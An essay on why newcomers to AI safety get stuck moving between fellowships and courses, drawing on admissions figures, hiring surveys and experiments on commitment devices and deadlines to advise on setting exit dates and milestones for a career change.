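Some people go from one fellowship to another. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had done, or were still doing, one of nine fellowships that ought to lead straight to a job. Of these, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did another afterwards. The two groups include 139 people in total, so at least 13 people were in both and did three fellowships.

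The true shares are probably higher, because some of the 647 hadn't finished yet and, as Clay points out, people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. Clay estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. About 20% of fellows from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% from MATS.

Clay thought this looked inefficient. A commenter thought it was fine, since a fellowship provides a few months of money and mentoring for a career change, and some people need six months rather than three. Fellows also often do direct work, which is another reason not to count all of this as preparation. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, three quarters of the scholars who stayed on after the main programme published their results in some form. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), one member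 of its latest cohort had previously worked on policy proposals as a fellow of Talos, a European programme. A person in a third fellowship may therefore have been working on AI safety for a year already, but they still don't have a lasting job.

Such jobs are hard to find at the junior end. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight organisations on 17 June. Only 6% of them, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. This is one person's count from a single day, and it leaves out the big AI companies and unadvertised jobs. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published evidence, plausibly attributes the imbalance to a shortage of senior researchers to supervise juniors, which leads organisations to hire people who can already work alone.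 Meanwhile, the fellowships keep training more juniors. If most of them can't find a junior job straight away, another fellowship is a sensible way to pay the rent and stay in the field, even for those who are willing to start work.

### Making something instead

Joe Rogero tells many newcomers to do something instead of taking another course, though he has helped teach several courses and thinks some are quite good. He also tells people to apply for MATS if it seems to suit them, and to start something else the same day that doesn't depend on whether they get in. He advises them to pick a topic that fits them, set a deadline in weeks rather than months, and finish something other people can see.

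Rogero's example is a policy memo about enforcing the European Union's AI Act with open-source intelligence, meaning information anyone can gather from public sources. The memo compares this with how people already monitor the spread of nuclear weapons, and argues that civil society groups could help check on high-risk AI systems. It took about a month of part-time work. Rogero calls it niche and imperfect, which is part of his point. It was also the final project for an AI safety course. That weakens the contrast between courses and doing things, because a course that ends in a readable piece of work supplies the deadline that people working alone often lack. Courses that end in only a certificate are the ones to be wary of.

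A commenter who had worked in technology for 22 years objected that making anything takes free time, so the advice assumes a fairly privileged reader. The commenter also argued that a small group of organisations controls the funding and decides what counts as an opportunity, so it is unreasonable to urge people without those organisations' approval to do work that others will probably dismiss unread.

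Rogero accepted the first point. He doesn't recommend that people who are barely coping take on more, although he thinks they could spend a few minutes calling their political representative. He rejected the second, saying that no organisation he had worked for controlled the narrative and that he had seen good people change things in their own time, with some slack, savings and luck. He had even taken direction from someone who dropped out of high school. The commenter wasn't satisfied and asked him to name one complete outsider who had changed how the field thinks or spends its money.

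That is a very demanding test for a first memo. Most people who write one want to be hired, and for this purpose the commenter seems too pessimistic. The employers who answered 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised publishing one's work, because it lets them see what an applicant can do. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers look for a record of either years of experience or a few impressive projects.

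These statements describe what employers want, but their choices may be less open-minded. MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations were more closely linked to selection than any other kind its applicants offered. One person who has done a lot of hiring in effective altruism thought of four successful recruits who hadn't looked especially committed to the cause. Two or three of them might have been rejected if the person reading their CVs hadn't happened to recognise what made them stand out. So the commenter is partly right that outsiders start at a disadvantage. A memo will probably help its writer more if someone known in the field has read it and is willing to say so.

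### When applying becomes the preparation

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recounts how its writer began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships. The rejections continued as the number of applicants rose. The writer came to think that repeated applications reward looking competent over being competent, started offering existing projects specific help, and then no longer saw improving a LinkedIn profile as very important.

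Applying can gradually turn into preparation. Applicants need a portfolio, references and evidence of commitment, and after a rejection they may conclude that one of these is too thin. They spend the next few months improving it, then apply again. Committing to anything else seems premature while they wait for a decision. Each step is reasonable, but all the effort goes into becoming a better applicant. One commenter applied to a programme that teaches machine learning. The programme rejected them and suggested adding AI safety projects to their sparse GitHub page, but they couldn't build those projects without first learning what the programme taught.

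Some of this effort may not make applicants better at the work. In three successive cohorts, MATS found that applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted fairly well who got a place but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Only people who got in received ratings, and most of them presumably scored well, so the comparison may understate how well the scores predict those ratings. Still, an applicant who spent two months practising for such a test might have gained a place without becoming a noticeably better researcher.

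Some commenters on the post saw value in applying. One became a better writer through work tests, received helpful feedback and learned what different organisations do, but added that this depends on getting past the first round. Another suggested spending roughly 80% of the time on projects and 20% on applications, but admitted that the numbers were random. The post's writer also didn't want to discourage anyone who had a good chance of being accepted.

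Offering help directly has its own drawbacks. A commenter who had started this way recommends finding people who do good work, planning one concrete way to speed it up, and emailing them, ideally through a shared contact. Most will say no, and those who say yes usually can't pay a stipend. Volunteers also have no group of fellow students to help them stay motivated. Of two readers who described their attempts, one was a few months into a paper and tentatively hopeful about it, and the other stopped after about two months because feedback came too slowly.

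Unpaid labour caused more disagreement. When someone proposed linking to the post in every rejection letter, another reader worried that it would sound like "we're not going to fund you; you should totally do it for free instead". The writer argued that people already spend many unpaid hours on applications and could spend the same hours on useful work. That is fair as long as the hours are the same. But ten hours a month spent on applications aren't enough for a full-time volunteer post, and applications offer some chance of a salary.

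The writer also assumes that organisations prefer to hire volunteers whose work they have seen. There is one good example, from a supporter who handed over a set of widely used AI safety resources to a volunteer who had been helping competently. The supporter considers this an excellent move, but describes the volunteer gaining responsibility, not a wage.

Another objection came from a commenter who argued that lobbying on policy is difficult without the right network, skills and credentials, and that people who don't know what they are doing can cause harm. The writer replied that the work could be safe and take very little effort, such as offering to correct mistakes on an organisation's website. A supporter then pointed out that the writer had gone into a form of policy advocacy this way. The writer agreed that the objection therefore still applied, and described the safeguards as learning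 from others, working in short steps and asking for criticism, while trusting that sensible people would speak up about anything harmful.

The last of these safeguards is weak. A legislative assistant who has a bad meeting with an inexperienced volunteer is unlikely to report it to anyone who could correct the problem. But a beginner who botches a replication of a machine learning paper mostly wastes their own time. So "just start" is much better advice for research, writing and small practical jobs than for lobbying, where a newcomer should first find someone experienced to work under.

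### Postponing and being turned away

Someone who keeps being turned away from the field can look just like someone who keeps putting off starting, because both take courses and say they hope to begin next year. The admissions figures show how easily repeated rejection can happen.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, covers the summer 2026 cohort. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screening by a language model, 804 reached the stage at which mentors choose, and 519 of those reached a work test or interview. MATS made offers to 126 applicants (5.7%). The number of places has grown since summer 2025, but more slowly than the number of applications. The programme had 98 fellows that summer, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 1,454 applications for that round, so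 about 6.7% of applicants became fellows.

Many other fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* said the Future Impact Group's programme was fairly accessible to beginners in 2023 but now accepts less than 2% of applicants. SPAR, a part-time research programme, accepted around 18% in a recent round, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025).

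The applicant who reported that figure nearly missed out because of a misunderstanding about how the selection worked. SPAR first sent a rejection from every project, but two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised and wrote to ask what had happened. After a conversation with the organisers, the applicant got a place. Someone who accepted the first email without questioning it would have been looking for another course.

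About a quarter of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 15.2% of returning applicants were ranked for an offer or the waiting list by at least one mentor's project, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Among applicants who reached the mentors' stage in empirical research, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS concludes that mentors didn't see the two groups very differently, but a gap of 11 percentage points is not small.

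Returning applicants may have done better because they had improved, because they had learned how to fill in the form, or because the weaker ones had given up, so the result doesn't show that another year of preparation raised anyone's chances. In any case, projects ranked none of the other 85%. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announces three cohorts a year, and on that schedule a capable applicant could be rejected five times in less than two years.

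Asking what someone has applied for, and what they would do if accepted, helps tell the two cases apart. Suppose two engineers are both on their third course. The first has applied for nine jobs and four fellowships and would start any of them next month. She isn't deferring, and needs either a different kind of application or an honest opinion on her chances. The second has applied for nothing because he wants to finish the course first. If he can't say what he will do afterwards, he is deferring indefinitely, even if the course keeps him busy.

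The cases can also merge. After her thirteenth rejection, the first engineer might enrol on a fourth course with no plan beyond it, and her exclusion would then have become deferral. The second might apply once a year to the most competitive fellowship he can find, partly because he knows he won't get in. His willingness to apply for less prestigious work would show whether he wants to start.

Other people face obstacles that no course or other preparation would remove. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sets aside applicants who can't get a visa, live in the wrong place or can't come at the right time. A commenter under *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants elsewhere are for technical people.

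Rejection letters often encourage people to make more applications and take more courses. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes letters from about 20 organisations, collected from recipients and from the organisations themselves. Almost all advised applying again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. Someone who has already taken all of BlueDot's courses can reasonably find that recommendation maddening. Many organisations send everyone the same letter, although applying again is good advice for someone who only just missed a place and poor advice for someone who applied to the wrong kind of programme.

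A few programs send more informative rejections. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, has seven versions of its rejection message, including separate ones for people who nearly got in, people who are overqualified and people who chose the wrong track. It invites the overqualified applicants to teach. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* also praises Lateral Workshop for telling its top rejected applicants that they were close. Applicants who know how close they were can tell whether another few months of study is likely to get them in.

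### What the published outcomes can and can't tell

Programmes publish figures on what happens to their alumni, which might show how many people get stuck. Richards summarised a 2024 survey of the first four MATS programmes. The MATS extension retrospective reported on its scholars at the end of the same year, and BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* traced the participants in one course. Programmes also make shorter claims on their own pages, including Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, which describes a research fellowship similar to MATS.

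| Source | Whom it counts | Outcome | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards | 72 MATS alumni | 78% working on alignment, including independently | The 54% of alumni who didn't answer |
| *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* | Scholars in an extension cohort of 36 | 61% full-time on AI safety within five months | Fellows who didn't do the extension |
| MATS | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% working in AI alignment, transparency and security | The 2026 cohorts |
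| Constellation | Astra's first cohort | Over 80% full-time in AI safety | Later cohorts |
| Clay | 647 LinkedIn profiles | About 80% still in the field | Half to two thirds of alumni |
| BlueDot Impact | 342 participants in 2022 | 5% working on AI safety at the start, 36% later | Anyone who ignored the survey and left no trace online |
| BlueDot Impact | Course graduates | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | People who didn't finish |

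The alumni who didn't answer could change these numbers a great deal. If the 72 who answered were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni. The 78% would fall to 36% if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, and rise to 90% if they had all stayed. Neither is likely, but people with good news are usually more willing to answer.

The figures depend just as much on definitions. BlueDot's 25% and 36% concern different courses, periods and kinds of job, and 80,000 Hours counted nearly 1,000 full-time workers among more than 7,000 BlueDot participants, or about 14%. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged each profile by eye. Several of these figures could well count a person in their third fellowship as a success, so the 80% may include some people who are still moving from one programme to the next.

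*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* compared 17 programmes and found that only two publish the response rate behind their outcome claims, and that every programme that estimates its own effect does so by asking participants what they would have done otherwise. All of these programmes score their applicants and keep their contact details, so they could instead compare the last people they accepted with the first they turned down, who were probably almost as good. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in the field two years later, the programme's effect would be about ten percentage points. No programme has made this comparison. AI Safety Camp, on a budget of at most $300,000 a year, is the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

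Even that comparison wouldn't reveal much about deferral unless somebody asked the rejected applicants what they did next and why. The MATS extension retrospective comes closest. Five months after the programme, 17% of scholars hadn't found employment, 6% were upskilling in industry and 22% were doing a PhD. The first group had presumably looked for work and not found it, which is exclusion rather than deferral. The others might have been deferring or following a definite plan, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two. If the percentages are of all 36 scholars, only two people were upskilling in industry. Richards reports that 54% of those surveyed had applied for a job and got past the first interview round, but this doesn't separate people who failed at the first round from people who never applied.

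The admissions figures can't separate the two groups either, because they cover only people who applied. The employer surveys describe whom organisations want and don't follow candidates. Most people who are deferring indefinitely have probably not applied for anything, so they appear in none of these counts. No figure here measures how common indefinite deferral is, and the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that it is widespread or that nearly everyone stuck in preparation has been rejected.

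### Preparing for the wrong kind of work

After completing Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, Clay spent six months thinking about priorities and applying unsuccessfully to one fellowship after another. In 2025 Clay argued that the field's entry routes are largely to blame, because they select and train researchers when the greatest need is for people in other roles. Clay found more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants.

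The effects build on one another. Newcomers see mostly research fellowships, so they conclude that research is the way in and work towards it. People who get a place are more likely to stay, and some later move into policy or management, which may be only their second-best skill. Those who don't may leave, even though a person who falls just short as a researcher could be outstanding at advocacy. Clay also thought that a research fellowship impresses employers hiring for other jobs, so someone with a business degree and years of management experience might look less committed than a former MATS fellow, even for a post managing people. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the question and claimed only moderate confidence.

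An experienced recruiter disagreed about the managers and, if forced to choose, would take the former fellow. The recruiter had trained such people to manage others before, and giving a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities is much harder. A mathematician who had worked as a civil servant agreed. The mathematician had once taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out. These are good reasons to want researchers in charge of research teams, but they have little bearing on who should run an organisation's finances, press work or events.

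Evidence from employers mostly supports Clay's view of where the shortage is. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that, in two surveys, organisations struggled most to fill senior posts in management and operations. Respondents to 80,000 Hours' survey named chiefs of staff and people with policy experience among the hardest to find. These jobs are still hard to get. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations, and personal connections seem the most likely way to get one. A commenter on Clay's argument suggested that employers hesitate to train juniors in these roles partly because bad operations work can do an organisation real damage, whereas a beginner's bad research usually harms nobody.

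Some programmes have begun to admit people for work other than research. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited people with experience in communications, events, fundraising and programme management, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* introduced a track for founding organisations and building the field. These will help some people the research fellowships would have rejected, but they also give non-researchers programmes to wait for, as researchers already have. Finance is one of the areas in which AI safety organisations often hire from outside the field, so an accountant who has run a charity's finances for five years can apply for a finance job at one now.

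## Setting an exit date that holds

An exit date is a date, set in advance, for leaving a job or course of study and starting direct work. A break-even calculation can show roughly how much more preparation is worthwhile, but the person still has to choose a date and act on it. Economists and psychologists have tested what helps people keep commitments like this, mostly in experiments with students, smokers and savers. The results are less encouraging than popular advice about deadlines suggests.

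### What to write down

Suppose a software engineer decides at the end of October 2026 to leave her job and work on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. She has $18,000 saved and can add $6,000 a month. She might promise to leave in either of two ways.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Next spring | Friday 30 April 2027 |
| Act | Move into AI safety | Email my manager eight weeks' notice, then start the testing project I've agreed with its lead on Monday 28 June |
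| Savings | A bit more than I have now | $54,000 |
| Who checks | Nobody | Sam, who gets a copy of the email by 6 pm |
| Reasons to extend | If it turns out to be a bad time | Once, to 30 July, if I or someone I support falls seriously ill, an unavoidable bill takes my savings below $45,000, or the project lead postpones the start |

The weak promise lets her keep delaying without clearly breaking it. In April her team is preparing a release, so she decides that May is still spring. In June she has more money but would like a bit more. Nobody asks, and by August she is telling friends that autumn would be better. Jonny Spicer's plan in May 2023 to try moving to direct work immediately had a similar weakness, because it named no act that he or anyone else could check for. With the strong version, Sam can check at six o'clock whether the email has arrived.

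The act a person commits to should take a few minutes and depend only on her. "Have a job in AI safety by 30 April" doesn't qualify because employers decide who gets hired, and someone with thirty rejections would miss the date without having put anything off. That person could promise to begin a named project instead. A parent who can't give up a salary could promise to start spending Saturday mornings on one from a particular weekend. A doctoral student might promise to send applications to five named teams by 1 October of her fifth year.

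Her savings target covers 18 months at $3,000 a month, and she will reach it after exactly six months of saving. Her pay during two months' notice gives her some slack. She should also choose the date around events she already knows about. If her bonus arrives in March, the date should fall after it so that the bonus can't become a reason to wait.

Sam shouldn't be a teammate who would be sorry to see her go. Sam asks whether she sent the email and also decides whether one of the listed events has happened. If she made that decision herself, she could probably persuade herself that a bad cold was a serious illness.

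### How much missing the date has to cost

Even a precise promise can fail if breaking it has no consequences. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that penalizes abandoning a plan or makes it difficult. With soft devices, such as a public promise or a friend who checks on progress, the penalty is mainly embarrassment. Hard devices include a signed start date or a deposit that is forfeited if the plan is abandoned.

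The example of the comfortable engineer shows roughly how strong the device must be. Resigning now felt to her like a burden of 10 units. Resigning a month later would be a burden of 12, but it felt like only 8.4 because she weighted the future at 0.7. If she feels the same on 30 April, waiting will be 1.6 units more attractive than acting. If missing the date brings an immediate penalty of more than 1.6 units, she will send the email. If the penalty comes a month later, she discounts it too, so it must exceed 1.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.3 units.

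She would agree to this in October, because April and May are both still in the future then. She gives them the same weight, so she prefers 10 units in April to 12 in May.

To put the penalty in money, she could ask how much she would pay to skip the unpleasantness of resigning. If the answer is $1,000, a unit is worth $100, and the penalty must exceed $160 if she feels it immediately, or about $230 if she feels it a month later. The second figure is safer because losing money mostly means having less to spend later.

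The penalty must grow if the effort turns out larger than she expected.

| Effort of acting on the day | Penalty needed, felt at once | Penalty needed, paid a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

Halving the effort from 10 to 5 almost removes the need for a penalty. She can do much of the work beforehand by drafting the resignation email in October, reading her contract and finding out what happens to her health insurance.

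Once she has paid a single fine, she faces the same choice in May with nothing at stake and can wait as long as she likes. She should owe the penalty again for every month she misses.

People who underestimate their present bias also set the penalty too low. If the engineer believes her weight on the future is 0.8, she expects waiting to feel like 9.6 in April and thinks a penalty of 0.5 will be plenty. On the day, waiting feels like 8.9 including the penalty, so she waits anyway and loses the 0.5 without gaining anything.

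### What happened when people staked money

That mistake seems to be common. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) gives the same rule as above for the smallest penalty that works. The penalty must cover the gap between the sacrifice of acting today and what the later benefit feels like today. Anett John then tested commitment contracts on 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees. A bank offered a random half of them an account with a fixed schedule of deposits and a default penalty that customers chose themselves. Anyone who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid the penalty, according to an earlier summary she wrote under the name Hofmann, also titled *When commitment fails*.

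About 27% of those offered the account took it, and 55% of them defaulted, paying a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after people opened the account, and most of the others who signed up completed the plan. John argues that the penalties were probably too small, since bad luck would have caused defaults at all stages. People who seemed more aware of their own present bias were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

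On average, offering the account still raised bank savings by 429 pesos compared with a control group, nearly three times as much as offering an account that only locked money away. So a device can help a group on average even when most of the people who use it lose money.

Deposits to stop smoking had a similar result. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. After saving for six months, smokers took a urine test for nicotine and got their money back only if they passed. Otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% accepted the offer. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months.

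The effect is only three points because it is averaged over everyone offered the account, and few people accepted. If the offer did nothing for those who refused it, it raised quitting among those who accepted by about 27 points. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, 66% of those who accepted failed to quit. So of every 100 people who signed, roughly 27 quit because of the contract, 7 would have quit anyway and 66 lost their deposit.

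Some clients also had frequent visits from people who collected the deposits, and J-PAL notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the visits. This is a reason to back an exit date with both a stake and a friend who asks about it. Two of the researchers also had an interest in commitment contracts. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK, which offers such contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

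John compared how often people followed through on different contracts.

| What people committed to | What they lost by failing | Share who followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a savings goal within a year | Access to the savings | 10% |
| Losing weight, in a commercial bet | $143 on average | 20% |
| Passing a nicotine test after six months | The deposit | 34% |
| Completing the savings plan in John's experiment | 150 to 300 pesos | 45% |
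| Never going 14 days without visiting a gym | $58 on average | 63% |
| Meeting a target for data entry at work | Half the day's pay | 97% |

These rates don't show how many people would have succeeded without a contract, and losing weight is harder than typing. But the data-entry workers, who did far better than anyone else, chose cautious targets and faced a large loss. The engineer can copy both features by promising only to send an email and staking more than she thinks she needs to.

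Raising the penalty adds fairly little to the doctoral student's expected loss if her exit date is six months away. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something happening that would make leaving unwise, and that she would incur the penalty even then. Over six months, she has a 17% chance of being penalized for bad luck. Doubling the penalty from 2.3 units to 4.6 adds about 0.4 units to her expected loss from bad luck, while a single month of procrastination sets her back 2. Over five years, the chance rises to 84%, and she would most likely be penalized for a change in circumstances, so hard commitment devices suit dates a few months away.

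Forfeited money usually goes to charity, which doesn't work well for someone in effective altruism who already donates. If she would have given the $500 in December anyway, losing it in April is no penalty, so the money has to go somewhere she wouldn't otherwise have sent it.

A signed start date is often a better hard commitment device than putting money at stake. Someone is expecting her on 28 June, and she would have to tell them she isn't coming, which is unpleasant at once rather than in a month. The signed date also shows that there is real work for her. Only people with an offer can use this device, though a volunteer could arrange a first meeting with the project's lead and agree to bring something to it.

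### Promises, friends and if-then plans

Soft commitment devices, such as a public promise, are free to set up, but their strength is harder to judge. The penalty for breaking a public promise is embarrassment. That penalty may be close to zero if the person's friends are kind and say "these things take time", but if they would be disappointed, it may be large enough to stop her from telling them she has changed her mind. It's safer for her to promise one person that she will either act or explain why not.

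A reminder alone, such as a note on the fridge with the exit date, will probably have little or no effect. The smoking experiment also gave some people cards to help them manage cravings. J-PAL reports that more than 99% accepted the cards, but a year later fewer than half remembered them and knew where they were, about 5% said they still used them, and the cards had no effect on quitting.

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a specific situation to an action: "If it is 10 am on Friday 30 April, I will open my drafts folder and send the email." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the situation then prompts the action, so the person doesn't have to decide again. In an experiment by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), such plans helped people start as soon as the opportunity they had planned for arrived.

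Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests, with more than 8,000 participants, and found that making a plan improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If results followed a bell curve, the average person with a plan would have done better than about 74% of people without one. This is a large effect for something that takes a minute, though the true effect may well be smaller because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

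A plan can also prepare her for an obstacle. Managers often respond to a resignation with a pay rise or a promise of more interesting work, and she might accept because she is surprised. "If my manager makes me an offer, I will say that I'll reply on Monday, and call Sam" gives her a weekend to think about it. But an if-then plan helps someone who means to act but lets the moment pass. It won't do much for an engineer who remembers her plan at 10 am and decides that May would be better.

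### The evidence on deadlines

Many people who recommend self-imposed deadlines rely, directly or indirectly, on Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). In their first study, executives on a 14-week MBA course had three papers to write and could choose earlier due dates, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. Around 70% set at least one early deadline, although this could only reduce their flexibility. In the second study, people had three weeks to find errors in three long, meaningless texts. They earned 10 cents for each error and lost $1 for each day a text was late. Those with evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters did best, those who set their own came second, and those with only a final deadline did worst.

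The second study's results have not replicated. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated it with 124 people after publishing their methods and hypotheses. They doubled the payments and penalties, and chose a sample large enough to give them a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. More than 93% of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so for each of the first two texts, but errors found, days late and earnings were statistically indistinguishable across the three groups. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people the year before gave the same result. The journal that published the original study published the replication in July 2026 under the same title.

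The replication differed from the original. Neither original researcher could supply the instructions, and participants worked online rather than on paper. Fewer than half submitted all three texts, whereas everyone in the original apparently did. But Hyndman and Bisin point out that the average payments in the original don't match its payment rule, under which many participants should have lost money. At the very least, the 2002 result isn't a good reason to set an exit date.

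Two other experiments found that deadlines could do harm. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, offered 74 students $95 to spend 75 hours studying in a library over five weeks. Some also had to reach 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second and so on, or lose the whole payment. Of the 38 students with these weekly deadlines, 15 finished (39.5%), compared with 22 of the 36 who had only the final deadline (61.1%). The sample was small and the gap fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.062), so it could be due to chance. The published version, *Field and online experiments on self-control* (2011), also concludes that the weekly deadlines lowered completion.

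The students with weekly targets don't seem to have been lazier. When Burger and colleagues retroactively applied the weekly rule to the 36 students who hadn't been subject to it, they found that only 14 would have met it. The rule would have excluded eight students who fell behind at some point but caught up and finished. The targets may also have discouraged people from starting, since nine of the 38 students who had them never logged an hour, compared with two of the 36 who didn't.

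In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020), New York University students alphabetised long lists of words. One group of 197 had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each, and couldn't submit a list after its deadline. Students with no early deadlines completed 47.0% of the lists, those with imposed deadlines 40.6% and those who could set their own 36.8%. The difference between the first and last figures was statistically significant.

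Many of these students started just before a deadline, made mistakes and ran out of time. After giving up on one list, they usually gave up on the rest. Bisin and Hyndman think that people who set themselves deadlines were too confident that they would finish and that they would try again after a failed attempt. The engineer could make the same mistake if she left everything until 30 April. She should read her contract, agree the project and draft the email by the end of March, so that she only has to send it on 30 April.

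### From word lists to a career

Changing career happens once, whereas most of the deadline experiments used several tasks in a row. Bisin and Hyndman also gave 81 students a single list to complete within a week for $20. The students they classified as present-biased put the work off, but in the version with three lists, present-biased students behaved much like everyone else. Repeating a task may remind people to control themselves, and someone who will resign only once doesn't get that reminder.

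The single list is therefore the closest comparison, but its result is inconclusive. Of the students who could set an earlier deadline, 57.1% finished, compared with 45.6% of those who couldn't. With so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points in favour of having no choice to 33 points in favour of having one. Only 31% of the students with the choice set an early deadline, and they finished slightly less often than the rest of their group. That may be because the worst procrastinators were the ones who wanted a deadline, but there is little reason here to think the deadlines helped.

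The experiments also measured whether people finished hours of work, while an exit date requires one short, unpleasant act. A student is much more likely to run out of time to alphabetise 150 words than to send an email, so there is reason to hope that exit dates do better. The smoking contract is less similar to an exit date than it looks, because a smoker has to resist cigarettes every day for six months.

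However, the participants knew that their task was worth doing. Finding another error earned 10 cents, and quitting smoking is good for almost any smoker. The engineer may have picked the wrong project or misjudged her abilities, and she could learn something between October and April that should change her mind. A commitment device that makes her act anyway is therefore less useful to her than to a smoker.

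The people who accepted these contracts were also unusual, since nine in ten of the smokers and nearly three quarters of the savers turned them down. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if advisers pressed every hesitant newcomer to put down a deposit. People whose real obstacle is money or rejection would be the worst affected, because they would miss the date through no fault of their own and then lose their deposit.

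So an exit date is useful mainly as a test of whether the engineer will leave, and less as a way to make her work harder. Without one, she can put off leaving for years while sincerely believing that she's about to go. If her date is 30 April, she finds out that day whether she was right, even if the date did nothing to motivate her.

### Extensions, and breaking the date for good reason

Exit dates most often fail because people postpone them. If the engineer formally extends hers by three months four times, she loses a year, just as she would have if she had kept saying "next month".

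A good reason to extend is something she didn't know when she set the date and would have allowed for if she had, such as a parent's stroke. A busy quarter isn't a good reason, because most quarters are busy and she could have expected one. Another useful course, a new forecast of when AGI will arrive, and the feeling that she isn't ready aren't good reasons either, because she could give them as easily in July as in April. Doubts about her skills count only if she has received an outside judgement since October that supports them.

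If something serious happens that isn't on the list, Sam can ask whether she would have listed it had she thought of it. If she extends, she should set the new date that same day, no later than the limit she wrote down, because an extension "until things settle down" turns the strong promise back into the weak one.

If the second date passes too, she shouldn't set a third. She can send the email that week or tell Sam that she's staying, which also ends the deferral. She can return to the idea when her circumstances have changed, but she would be making a new plan, not extending the old one.

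A date can also fail by forcing someone to make a move that has become a mistake. Suppose that in March the testing project loses its funding, so leaving would now make the engineer 30 units worse off than staying. A penalty of 5 units is enough to stop her from dawdling, but she would sensibly pay it and keep her job. A penalty of 50 would make her leave even though staying is better. This is why John finds that people who understand their own bias do best to choose the smallest penalty that works. Most people don't understand their bias that well, so a penalty of two or three times the calculated amount seems reasonable, but a year's savings seems too much.

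Some commitments put no limit on what she could lose, because nobody can undo them. Resigning in October would ensure that she leaves in April, and so would giving up her flat, but she couldn't then act on anything she learned in between. Before making the promise, she can write down what would extend it and what would cancel it, such as the project losing its money or a trial week showing that she dislikes the work. If one of these happens, she owes no penalty. She tells Sam, looks for another project, and sets a date for that one if she still wants to go.

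## Building a transition plan from milestones

An exit date sets when preparation ends, but someone can spend all the months before it on the wrong things. A milestone is an observable result, due by a set date, that determines the next step in a plan. A series of milestones lets a person notice problems while they still have a salary and time to change course.

### Results that other people can judge

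A good milestone is a piece of work that a stranger could look at and find fault with, such as a policy memo that is online and that someone in the field has read, a published result reproduced with code that others can run, or a task that an organisation asked for and now uses. "Study machine learning for 100 hours" and "finish the course" are less useful, even though each has a clear end point, because a person can do either without being able to do the job or knowing what to do next.

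The largest body of experiments on tracking progress is mostly about health. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 studies that randomly assigned some people to monitor their progress towards a goal. People who monitored their behaviour, such as what they ate, improved that behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations on average, a large effect. But outcomes, such as their weight, improved by only 0.14, too little to distinguish from zero. Monitoring the outcome itself improved it by 0.62. By analogy, someone who logs study hours will probably study for more hours but may come no closer to being employable.

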